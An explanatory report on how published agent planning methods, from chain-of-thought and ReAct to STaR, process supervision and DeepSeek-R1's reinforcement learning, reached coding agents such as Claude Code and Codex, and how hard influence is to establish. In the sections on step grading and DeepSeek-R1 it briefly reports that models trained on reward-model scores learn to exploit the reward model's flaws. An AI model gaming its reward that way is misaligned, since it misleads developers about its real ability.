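# How published agent planning methods reached commercial AI agents, and how much they added

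## What agent planning methods are, and how a paper can reach a product

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions, sees their results and continues until it finishes a task. An agent planning method is a procedure for making a model do this well. It might have the model write out its reasoning before it acts, keep a list of steps, review a failed attempt, or hand part of the work to a second model. Researchers published most of the well-known methods between 2022 and 2024. Companies now sell agents that edit software and write research reports, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. These products do many of the things the papers described, but it is harder to establish whether the resemblance comes from the papers and how much the methods contributed.

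### What one call to a model does

A language model completes text. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words. In *How coding agents work*, Willison gives an example in which the phrase "the cat sat on the" becomes six integers. The model then produces further tokens one at a time, and the software turns them back into text. This process, from prompt to output, is one call. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a chat program has to resend the whole conversation each time the user writes. Every model has a context window, which limits how many tokens one call can hold, input and output together.

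One call to a model can explain a concept or draft a function, but it produces only text. It cannot open files or run programs, which it would need to do to fix a bug. Raschka points out in *Components of A Coding Agent* that "fix the tests" is not a self-contained instruction, because the right action depends on the layout of the repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history), the command that runs the tests, and what the project's notes say about them. A reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, generates more tokens within the call but still cannot access the files.

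A model can sometimes answer a research question in one call, because it may have learned the answer in training, but it has no way to check that answer. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, and labelled a sample of the answers by hand. When the model reasoned in writing without access to Wikipedia, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures in the sample. When it could search, none of the sampled failures were of this kind, but 47% came from faulty reasoning and 23% from searches that returned nothing useful. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with search, at 27.4% compared with 29.4% without it.

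### What a scaffold adds

The scaffold is the set of prompts and code around a model that turns it into an agent. Its smallest working part is the tool call, a structured request by the model to run a function such as a search or a shell command. In Willison's example, the prompt instructs the model to end its reply with a function name and a city, inside a marker, whenever it needs a forecast. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes this request instead of an answer. The program finds the request in the text, runs the function, adds the temperature to the prompt and calls the model again to continue from the longer text.

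Repeating this gives the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. Each call to the model returns either a tool call or a final message to the user. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model returns a final message. The prompt grows at every step, and a long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent calls its program "purely mechanical": it runs the tools that the model requests, and the model determines when to stop.

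A harness is the scaffold a company ships in a product, with its tools, permissions, memory and interface. In UT Austin's course slides *Coding agent fundamentals*, Claude Code is the harness and Claude Fable 5 is the model. Other sources use the terms more loosely. Bolin uses "agent" and "harness" for the same program, while Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* defines an agent as an application that plans its own steps and calls tools. A trajectory is the full record of one run (reasoning, actions and results). Claude Code saves one on the user's disk by writing each message, tool use and result to a plain text file, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

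The loop at the core of an agent can be very small. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a teaching agent called Ark whose loop takes 18 lines of a 1,471-line program. With every call, Ark also sends the model a system prompt, which is 33 lines of standing instructions. The loop contains no planning, so any plan such an agent follows comes from its instructions or from the model. Running on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, Ark solved 8 of 10 small maintenance tasks, although Valente ran each task only once and wrote the design rules for the tasks himself. Earlier in development, he had tried two open-weight Qwen models, which performed poorly, especially at following the required reply format and producing usable patches.

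### A failing test, with and without the loop

Anthropic's Agent SDK is a toolkit that lets developers put Claude Code's loop into their own programs. Its documentation follows one request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", from start to finish. The tests are short programs that check whether the code in that file behaves as it should.

In the first case, a bare model receives only those six words. It can ask for the code, list common reasons why such tests fail, or write a plausible auth.ts for an application it has no information about. If the user pastes in the file and the error messages, the model may well propose a correct change. The user then has to carry out the loop by hand, applying the change, running the tests and pasting any new errors back into the chat.

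With a harness, the same request runs as follows:

1. The model requests a shell command that runs the tests. The harness executes it and returns the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of the test file, and the harness returns both.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and then a second run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model writes a short message reporting the fix. The message contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

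Anthropic counts four turns here, one for each pass through the loop, but Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the agent's reply. A developer can cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have stopped this run before the edit.

No planning method appears by name in the example, but each could be added to it. Chain-of-thought would add a few lines of reasoning about the failures before the edit, and ReAct would add such reasoning between the actions. A written plan would come before the first command. If the second test run had failed, an agent using Reflexion would have recorded what went wrong before trying again. An agent using tree search would draft several edits, score them and continue from the best. A skill would supply stored instructions for testing this project. An orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work, might send a subagent with its own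 context to find the relevant files and report back.

This run ended when the tests passed, but passing tests are weaker evidence of a correct fix than they look. In one of Ark's two failures, the repair passed every test the agent could see. It failed a hidden test because an order whose customer had no identification number still raised the wrong kind of error.

### The papers and products in order

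The main papers appeared within twenty months:

- January 2022: Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked intermediate steps into the examples in a prompt.
- October 2022: Yao and colleagues interleaved written reasoning with actions and their results in ReAct.
- March 2023: *Reflexion* (2023) turned feedback on a failed attempt into a written note for the next attempt.
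- March 2023: *CAMEL* (2023) set models to work on a task by talking to each other in assigned roles.
- May 2023: *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) had a model propose several next steps, evaluate them and search among them.
- May 2023: *Voyager* (2023) gave a Minecraft-playing agent a growing library of skills, with no change to the underlying model.
- August 2023: *MetaGPT* (2023) organised agents as a simulated software company with specialised roles.
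- August 2023: *AutoGen* (2023) offered a general framework for building applications out of conversations between agents.

The products came mostly later:

- 2023: OpenAI added function calling to its programming interface, so that a model could return a structured request to run a function that the developer had described.
- 2024 and 2025: Google and OpenAI released deep-research products, which search the web over many steps and write a report.
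- 2025: Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in the terminal.
- April 2025: OpenAI launched Codex CLI, its own terminal agent, by Bolin's account.
- 2025: Google released Gemini CLI, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, groups with Claude Code as a tool for delegating coding tasks from the terminal.
- 2026: These harnesses continued with newer models; Codex, for example, carried a separate set of instructions for GPT-5.2-Codex in January.

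January 2022 is a convenient but somewhat arbitrary starting point. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, notes that Nye and colleagues had already improved models' reasoning with intermediate computations they called scratchpads. Wei and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2021 that trained models to write out intermediate steps. Among systems that act, OpenAI's WebGPT was already using the internet to answer questions in 2021. It learned to do so through imitation and reinforcement learning (training by reward) rather than from examples in a prompt.

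### Three routes from paper to product

A method can enter a product through the code and prompts of the harness. Ark, an academic harness, is a documented case. Valente writes that his first aim was simply to follow ReAct, so Ark's system prompt requires every reply to contain a thought, an action and the action's input. He also drew on OpenAI's article about Codex and Anthropic's about Claude Code, so by 2026 university researchers were also taking ideas from products. For commercial harnesses, the evidence usually comes from the harness's structure. Valente reproduces a classification by Rombaut, based on source code, in which Codex CLI has a ReAct loop. This shows that Codex CLI and ReAct share a design, but not that OpenAI's engineers took it from the paper.

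Model training is a second way for a method to reach a product, and Yao and colleagues tried it in the original ReAct paper. They fine-tuned (further trained) two smaller PaLM models on 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached the correct answer. With prompting alone, ReAct had been the worst of four methods on models of that size. After fine-tuning it was the best, and the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model. Such training can make the original prompt unnecessary, a process called absorption, and the harness then contains no trace of the method. Companies also train models for particular harnesses. Raschka's example is OpenAI, which maintained GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.3-Codex as separate variants.

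Some methods reach developers mainly as advice and vocabulary. In its documentation, *How the agent loop works*, the small vendor Autohand lists "ReAct" as its coding agent's default strategy and "plan-and-execute" and "reflexion" as alternative settings. The diagram captions in Bolin's article describe a model that produces a thought and an action and then receives an observation. Those are ReAct's terms, but the article never mentions ReAct. Shared terms are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because a setting called "reflexion" may implement the paper's method or may only ask the model to check its work.

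### Adoption and earlier capability

If a product's code contains a ReAct loop, the company adopted the method, at least in the sense of using the same design. Determining whether the publication of ReAct made agents capable any sooner requires different evidence.

A widely used method may add little. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household. It traced ReAct's performance to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, rather than to the interleaving of reasoning and action that was supposed to make the method work. The finding concerns prompts built around worked examples, so an agent may still gain from running a test and reading the output. But the number of products with a ReAct loop doesn't measure how much ReAct contributed.

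*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that Tree of Thoughts clearly outperformed chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting on three tasks, but used a lot of computation. The developers of Tree of Thoughts had chosen tasks on which the other two techniques struggle. Such a comparison measures only what a method adds to a given model on given tasks. A later model trained to reason at length might gain much less from the same method.

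A method that does help might also have reached products without the paper. Once a model can request a tool, returning the result and calling the model again is a fairly obvious next step, and a company building agents could plausibly have taken it without reading about it. The loop may not have been the only workable approach to coding, either. Valente describes Agentless, a system that achieved competitive benchmark results while following a fixed sequence of locating the fault, generating a patch and validating it, without letting the model choose its next action. A paper can also persuade a laboratory to invest in agents even if its method never ships. The order of events is weak evidence of influence, since ReAct preceded Codex CLI by two and a half years, but OpenAI's own WebGPT preceded ReAct.

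## How to tell what is inside a closed agent product

Whether a paper influenced a product depends on what its engineers read and did, and the companies hold most of the records. OpenAI and Google develop Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in the open, so anyone can read the code. Anthropic ships Claude Code in compiled form, and the main outside studies of it rely on source code that became public by accident in March 2026. None of the three companies publishes the weights or training data of the models that drive these agents. Outsiders can therefore find much less evidence of a method that entered a product through training than of one that entered through the harness.

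### Open harness code

Source code is the best evidence of how a harness works. In Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, a reader can find the loop, the available tools and the conditions that end a run, and can cite an exact version for others to check. But *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's servers supply Codex with its prompts, in different versions for different models. OpenAI can change these prompts without releasing new software, so a prompt copied from the repository may not be the one in use.

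Code in a repository may also not run in practice. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) describes Moatless Tools, an open-source agent with a setting that switches between an ordinary loop and a tree search. You can tell from the code that both modes exist, but not how often anyone turns on the tree search.

A company can also replace an open agent with a closed one. Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to consumers on 18 June 2026 in favour of Antigravity CLI, whose source it does not publish. Barbaste and colleagues regard the July version they read as the last major open state of Google's harness.

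### The Claude Code disclosure

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. The package included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compressed code in a release to the readable original. Security researcher Chaofan Shou posted about the file on X the same day. Anyone could use it to recover the full codebase, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*. Developers copied about 512,000 lines across GitHub within hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained*. Anthropic attributed the release to human error in packaging, the newsletter AI Central reported in *Anthropic Goes Open Source*. NDTV, citing the media platform Odaily, also reported that Anthropic had exposed an early version of Claude Code in the same way in February 2025 and then withdrawn it.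 The files released in 2026 contained no model weights, so they exposed the harness but not how the model was trained.

A planning method could appear in the disclosed code without ever having run for a customer, because the code includes features that were never shipped. AI Central counted 44 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), about 20 of which controlled features that Anthropic had built but not shipped. One was KAIROS, a version of the agent that keeps working in the background. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, could not confirm that KAIROS was active in any released build. They also found that the model might have as few as three tools or more than forty, depending on the build and its settings.

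The copy is also out of date. Barbaste and colleagues had to work from the March source, although Anthropic was shipping version 2.1.206 by July 2026. They call this the weakest part of their study for reproducibility, because Claude Code's source is available only as a circulated copy, while the other ten harnesses have public histories that anyone can download.

### Prompts, posts and technical reports

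A published system prompt is direct evidence of what a company tells its model to do, but it doesn't show whether the model complies or would have behaved differently without the instruction. A missing instruction is even harder to interpret. According to Barbaste and colleagues, between April and July 2026 OpenAI edited the prompts for its newest Codex models to remove a rule against committing changes, and used feature flags instead. Someone comparing only the prompts would have concluded that OpenAI had abandoned the rule. If an instruction to write a plan disappeared in the same way, the company might have given up on plans, moved the step into code, or trained the model to plan without being told to.

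Engineering posts explain what developers were trying to do, which code seldom does. They are also selective, and a company may not build what it recommends. In four articles on agent design published between December 2024 and September 2025, Anthropic recommended simple loops over general-purpose frameworks, a small set of tools, and orchestrators that hand work to subagents. Barbaste and colleagues found that the harnesses of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral closely match this advice. They go further on frameworks, writing that every commercial provider "has followed" the advice, but concede elsewhere that the match does not establish causation. The companies may have faced the same problems and reached the same solutions independently. Barbaste and colleagues suggest interviewing the engineers but did not do so themselves.

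System cards are reports that companies publish with a new model, mainly about its evaluations and risks. They can show which scaffold a company used in its tests, but they are a poor source for the origin of a method. Many agents have no equivalent document. Liu and colleagues cite the MIT AI Agent Index, which found that only 13.3% of the agents it covers have a safety card of their own.

Laboratories that release their models' weights often also publish technical reports on the training, which can document absorption directly. Barbaste and colleagues cite Lingma SWE-GPT, whose developers trained the model together with the process it follows to resolve software issues. Such a report is good evidence about the laboratory that wrote it but weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, which may have reached similar behaviour with different data.

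It matters who cites a paper. Liu and colleagues cite the ReAct paper when they describe Claude Code's loop, but the label is theirs and does not show what Anthropic's engineers had read. Analysts also label the same product differently. Barbaste and colleagues count the coding tool Aider among the variants of ReAct, while Rombaut places it in its own category because the user chooses the files and the model has no tools to call. A researcher's move to a company is even weaker evidence. The researcher could bring a method along, but the move alone does not show that the company used it.

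### Three studies of source code

Most of what outsiders know about the structure of these harnesses comes from three studies published in 2026. In one, from April, Rombaut narrowed 22 candidates to 13 open-source scaffolds, each fixed at a particular commit (a saved version of the code). He compared them on 12 dimensions in three layers: how the agent decides what to do next, how it reaches tools and files, and how it manages context, stored state and models. He left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source code.

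Rombaut worked alone and made "substantial use" of AI coding assistants to trace and summarise unfamiliar code. He reports checking everything they produced against the source. In a later pass over 296 of his claims, he confirmed 267, corrected 19 (mostly line numbers) and accepted 10 as minor simplifications. These are good results, but he was checking his own work. He also left prompt design out of his dimensions, because comparing prompts would have required a separate study. This is a more serious limit for the history of planning methods, because his classification can completely miss a method that consists of a few lines of instructions.

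Liu and colleagues, also in April, focused on Claude Code and compared it with the open-source assistant OpenClaw. They sorted their evidence into three tiers: Anthropic's own documents, claims verified in named source files, and reconstructions from community analysis or from patterns in the code. They warn that source code cannot confirm Anthropic's reasons for a design. They therefore base their account of the human values behind the architecture on Anthropic's publications and statements by Claude Code's creators, and use the code to trace how those values might have been put into practice.

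The widely circulated claim that only about 1.6% of Claude Code is "AI decision logic" comes from this study. Liu and colleagues repeat it from a community estimate, which belongs in the lowest of their own tiers, and later use it as quantitative support for their view that the harness leaves decisions to the model. The figure depends on what one counts as decision logic, and even an exact count would be a poor guide to importance. Valente's Ark, for example, could do nothing without its loop, which takes up about 1.2% of the program.

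Barbaste and colleagues cover the largest number of commercial products. Their July edition describes eleven harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe and seven open-source projects. They compare seven parts of each, from the agent loop to how new capabilities are added. They had kept the April versions of eight of the harnesses, so they could see what had changed in three months. In April, only the two largest harnesses had their own sandboxing (isolation of the agent's commands from the rest of the computer) across operating systems, and the researchers inferred a link between size and sandboxing. The July edition showed that this was a mistake, because two of the newly added projects were of comparable size and had no such isolation.

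None of the three studies tested the agents against each other. Rombaut avoided benchmark comparisons because the agents use different models, which affect the scores more than the scaffolds do. Barbaste and colleagues judged that a common test would take ten times the effort of their paper. The studies can therefore show that a harness contains a planning method, but not that the method helps.

The three studies are also not independent confirmations. Six systems appear in both Rombaut's sample and that of Barbaste and colleagues, who also adopted some of his vocabulary. Barbaste and colleagues read Claude Code's source code from the same accidental release as Liu and colleagues. If that code differs from what Anthropic's customers were running, both studies contain the same error.

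### A scale for claims of influence

The tiers that Liu and colleagues use concern how well the evidence supports a description of Claude Code. Where a design came from is a separate matter, and a plain scale of four grades covers most cases, from weakest to strongest:

1. Resemblance: the product does what the paper describes. Codex CLI's ReAct loop belongs here.
2. Shared terms: the product or its documentation uses the paper's vocabulary, as Autohand does with its "reflexion" setting.
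3. Acknowledged source: the developers say where they got the idea. Valente does so for ReAct in Ark. Comments in the code of Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, credit OpenCode for its way of matching edits and Codex for its approval system.
4. Documented use: the product contains the original code, or a training report describes how the developers used the method to make training data. Alibaba's Qwen Code is a case of the former, because it is a fork (a modified copy) of Gemini CLI.

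The grades are rough, and a strong case in one can be more convincing than a weak case in the next. Shared terms such as "plan" and "reflect" prove little because they are ordinary words. The evidence from Codex is stronger. By July it had adopted hooks, which are commands that run at set moments such as before a tool call, and had given their events exactly the names that Claude Code uses. It had also gained a tool for importing Claude Code's saved sessions and settings. The matching names are not plausibly a coincidence, and the comparison with April shows that Claude Code had them first.

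All the borrowings that Barbaste and colleagues list for those three months are between products. This makes it harder to trace a method back to research, because an idea could pass from a paper into one harness and then into a rival's without the rival's engineers having read the paper. Forks also complicate counting. Qwen Code is a fork of Gemini CLI, so if both have a ReAct loop, they should count as one design decision.

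### A worked example: the missing frameworks

An agentic framework is a library of ready-made parts for building agents. Well-known examples include LangChain and AutoGen, which was distributed as software alongside the 2023 paper. Barbaste and colleagues expected the open-source harnesses to make some use of such libraries. They inspected every dependency manifest, the file in which a program lists the outside software it needs, and searched about four million lines of code for imports of LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and about a dozen others. None of the eleven harnesses imports any of these frameworks to run its agent. Gemini CLI does not even use Google's own frameworks, Genkit and ADK.

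The result depends partly on what counts as running an agent on a framework. OpenCode uses a Vercel library to communicate with model providers, and Aider can install LlamaIndex to answer questions about its own manual. Barbaste and colleagues count neither, which seems reasonable. Their description of the search is less clear. A footnote says they looked for libraries loaded while the program runs, but their section on limits excludes plugins loaded this way. At least one coding agent does use a framework, since Rombaut's sample includes Prometheus, whose developers built its control flow on LangGraph.

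The search makes it very unlikely that the eleven harnesses run AutoGen's code, but it can't show whether their developers used AutoGen's ideas. A team could read the paper, decide that agents should hand work to one another, and write its own version in Rust. Its manifest would look the same as that of a team that had never heard of AutoGen. Barbaste and colleagues find a main agent that delegates to subagents in seven of the eleven harnesses, but this is resemblance, the lowest grade on the scale, and a search for imports cannot raise or lower it. Such a search is even less informative for ReAct, because nobody has a reason to import a library for a method that fits in 18 lines.

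A product can reuse another product's design without reusing its code. After the disclosure in March, the community project Claw Code rebuilt Claude Code's architecture in Python and Rust. Its developers call it a clean-room derivative, meaning that they wrote new code instead of copying the original. A search for imported Anthropic libraries could therefore find nothing, even though the developers openly acknowledge the design's source.

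## Chain-of-thought: from a prompt to a trained behaviour

Chain-of-thought began as text in a prompt, but current reasoning models produce it because of their training, so it leaves even less trace in a harness than ReAct does. Its route from paper to product is still easier to follow than most, because researchers at Google, Stanford, OpenAI and DeepSeek (a Chinese laboratory that releases its models' weights) published work at several stages.

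### Worked steps in a prompt

A common way to use a language model in 2022 was few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples before the question and the model continues the pattern. Wei and colleagues changed only the answers in the examples. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. A standard prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version first shows the working, which is that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11.

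The prompt ends with a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the standard example. After the worked example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of arithmetic problems. The table shows some of their results on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

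| Model | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex (OpenAI's code model of the time) | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The previous best score was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned for the task and paired with a second model to check its answers. The largest PaLM model slightly exceeded that score with eight examples and no extra training.

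Small models gained little or got worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for improvement at about 100 billion parameters. That seems too high for PaLM, whose 62-billion-parameter version tripled its score with the prompt. On problems that needed only one step, the prompt made almost no difference or made results worse.

The gain may have come from the extra computation a model gets by writing more text before it answers, rather than from the reasoning itself. To test this, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots instead of the steps in one variant, and give its reasoning after the answer in another. Both variants performed only about as well as standard prompting. Writing only the equation didn't help much on GSM8K either. They also read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer, and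 found sound reasoning in 48. The other two were right by coincidence.

### "Let's think step by step"

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. They then called the model again, with the reasoning in the prompt, to get the final answer.

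Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples raised it to 48.7%, compared with 15.6% when the examples left out the working. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on showing the model how to reason. The sentence didn't help on commonsense questions, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Kojima and colleagues also found that performance with worked examples dropped when the examples were of a different type from the question.

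These results suggest that large models could already reason in steps and that the prompt led them to do it. If so, a developer might be able to train a model on its own written reasoning so that it reasons in steps every time.

### Training on reasoning that reached the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had already tried this in March 2022, two months after Wei and colleagues' paper. STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner, and it works as a loop:

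1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set.
2. Keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for the reasoning again. If the new reasoning reaches the answer, keep it and delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and repeat from the first step with the new model.

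The STaR paper used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On GSM8K, worked examples in the prompt barely helped the model, which scored 3.1% with them and 3.0% without. It scored 5.8% when fine-tuned to give answers directly and 10.7% when trained with STaR. That is still a poor score, but STaR let a small model benefit from reasoning in a way that prompting had not. On CommonsenseQA, STaR reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model about 30 times larger.

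Zelikman and colleagues describe the loop as an approximation to reinforcement learning with a very simple objective:

J = Σᵢ E[R(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)], where R = 1 if ŷᵢ = yᵢ and R = 0 otherwise

Here yᵢ is the correct answer to question i and ŷᵢ is the model's answer. E is the average over all the reasoning and answers the model might produce for that question, so J is the expected number of questions the model answers correctly. The reward depends only on the answer, but the model generates its reasoning and answer as one text, and training makes the whole text more likely whenever the answer is correct.

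With this objective, nobody has to write or grade the reasoning for the training questions. But bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck earns the same reward as sound reasoning. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so a random guess is right about a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more training data by sampling more varied reasoning, but this brought in more chains that were right by luck, and the resulting models were worse. The loop also needs a model that gets some questions right at the start, and GPT-2 could not start it even on arithmetic.

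### Grading each step

One way to deal with lucky chains is to grade every step, which researchers call process supervision. Outcome supervision grades only the final answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They paid people to label the steps in about 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, producing 800,000 labels.

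They used these labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores the work of the first. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies those probabilities to score the solution. A solution with steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores about 0.41, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

A model based on GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the best. This solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. On recent mathematics and science exams, the same method scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions. Uesato and colleagues had found no such advantage on grade-school problems in 2022. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels, and they suggest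 no single reason for the difference in results.

Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, so their paper is not the recipe for OpenAI's later reasoning models. They deliberately did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, although they called reinforcement learning "a natural next step".

According to *VeriGate* (2026), a model trained directly on such scores can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model without reasoning any better. Agents' actions are also hard to label. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a single agent action, unlike a line of algebra, is often not clearly right or wrong, so developers have to estimate its value from how the run ended.

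### Reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, with few details of how it had trained it. The first detailed account of a comparable model came from DeepSeek in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which they trained by reinforcement learning alone. Nobody showed it examples of good reasoning at this stage. The reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

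R = R_accuracy + R_format

The accuracy part came from comparing the final answer with the known answer or, for programming problems, running the code against tests. The format part required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of markers before the answer.

For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the training method, GRPO, compared them with one another. Each response received an advantage, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely:

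A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 follow the format. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. STaR discarded wrong answers, but here training makes the reasoning that produced them less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Other terms in the objective limit how much one update can change the model.

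During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly appeared more often in its reasoning. Guo and colleagues did not use a reward model to score either final answers or steps in these tasks, because in their experience models learned to exploit reward models in large-scale training. R1-Zero was therefore trained without process supervision in Lightman and colleagues' sense.

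DeepSeek's claim that this reasoning emerged from the reward is only partly convincing. The fixed training prompt included an instruction to think about the problem before answering, which served much the same purpose as Kojima and colleagues' sentence. The underlying model had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say this was unintentional. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened a way of writing that already appeared many times in that data.

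R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek used a longer process for R1 itself. DeepSeek first trained the model on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next, the model wrote many responses, and DeepSeek fine-tuned on the best, as in STaR. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, puts the data for this stage at about 800,000 samples, including tasks other than reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

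These extra stages mainly made R1 a better assistant. Its AIME score was 79.8%, hardly above R1-Zero's, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. R1 was not yet a model for agents. It could not use a search engine or a calculator, and it was not much better at software engineering than the earlier DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning in that area.

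### What happened to the prompt

Developers have little need to tell a model to reason if it already does so before every answer. In *Reasoning best practices*, a guide from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI advises developers to avoid chain-of-thought prompts with reasoning models, warning that "think step by step" may not improve the results and can sometimes make them worse. The Decoder, reporting on this advice, described chain-of-thought as "baked-in" to the models.

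Guo and colleagues found that few-shot prompts, which include worked examples and were the format in which chain-of-thought first appeared, consistently lowered R1's performance. They recommend describing the problem directly and specifying the answer's format. OpenAI is less strict and suggests trying a prompt without examples first. If developers do add examples, OpenAI advises matching them closely to the instructions, which fits what Kojima and colleagues found about mismatched examples in 2022.

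OpenAI gives no measurements with its advice, so it is hard to tell how much a chain-of-thought prompt now helps or hurts. In its guide to GPT-5.5, the company goes further and tells developers to describe the outcome they want and avoid step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. This recommendation does not come from a published experiment either.

Prompts can still affect how a model reasons. The same guide that warns against "think step by step" suggests encouraging the model to keep reasoning until its answer meets stated criteria. The harness also affects reasoning when an agent calls tools. OpenAI's API ignored the reasoning from earlier calls with o1 and o3-mini, even if a developer sent it back, but with o3 and o4-mini it keeps some of the reasoning next to a tool call, so the model doesn't have to restart its reasoning after each result.

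### Anthropic's "think" tool

In March 2025 Anthropic published another way to get Claude to reason between tool calls. It gave Claude a tool called "think", which takes a passage of text and adds it to the log. The tool retrieves no information and changes no files, and *The "think" tool* (Willison, 2025) says it "does nothing at all". Calling it lets Claude write out its reasoning during a run, after seeing what other tools returned. Claude also had a trained reasoning mode, extended thinking, but at the time this took place before Claude started its response.

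Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service in which an agent must follow a company's policies while it talks to a user and changes records. On the airline tasks, the model's success rate was 0.370 without the tool and 0.570 with the tool and a prompt containing examples of how to reason about a customer's request. On the retail tasks, where the policy is simpler, the tool alone raised the success rate from 0.783 to 0.812. Anthropic also reports an average improvement of 1.6% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues.

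Much of the gain in the airline result may have come from showing the model examples of reasoning, rather than from the tool itself. Without the examples, the tool did about as well as extended thinking, and both beat the baseline but fell well short of 0.570. None of the four setups Anthropic tested combined extended thinking with the examples, so the result does not isolate the tool's effect. Showing the model examples of reasoning is close to what Wei and colleagues did, but here it was done with a model that Anthropic had already trained to reason.

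Anthropic later changed its advice in a note at the top of the post. It now recommends extended thinking over the tool in most cases, saying that extended thinking has improved and works better with the rest of the system. A Japanese translation of the post dates the note to 15 December 2025, about nine months after the original. The note includes no new tau-bench scores.

### Who cites the papers

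The strongest link is between Wei and colleagues' prompt and STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues. For CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues took their ten example questions from that prompt, made small corrections to the reasoning, and used the result to generate training data. This use is documented, but STaR was a research experiment, not a product.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek cite Wei and colleagues in their abstract and Kojima and colleagues in their introduction, and credit both with showing that written steps improve performance. They also present R1-Zero as a reaction against part of that work. It kept the written steps but dropped the human examples, which they argue tie a model to human ways of solving problems.

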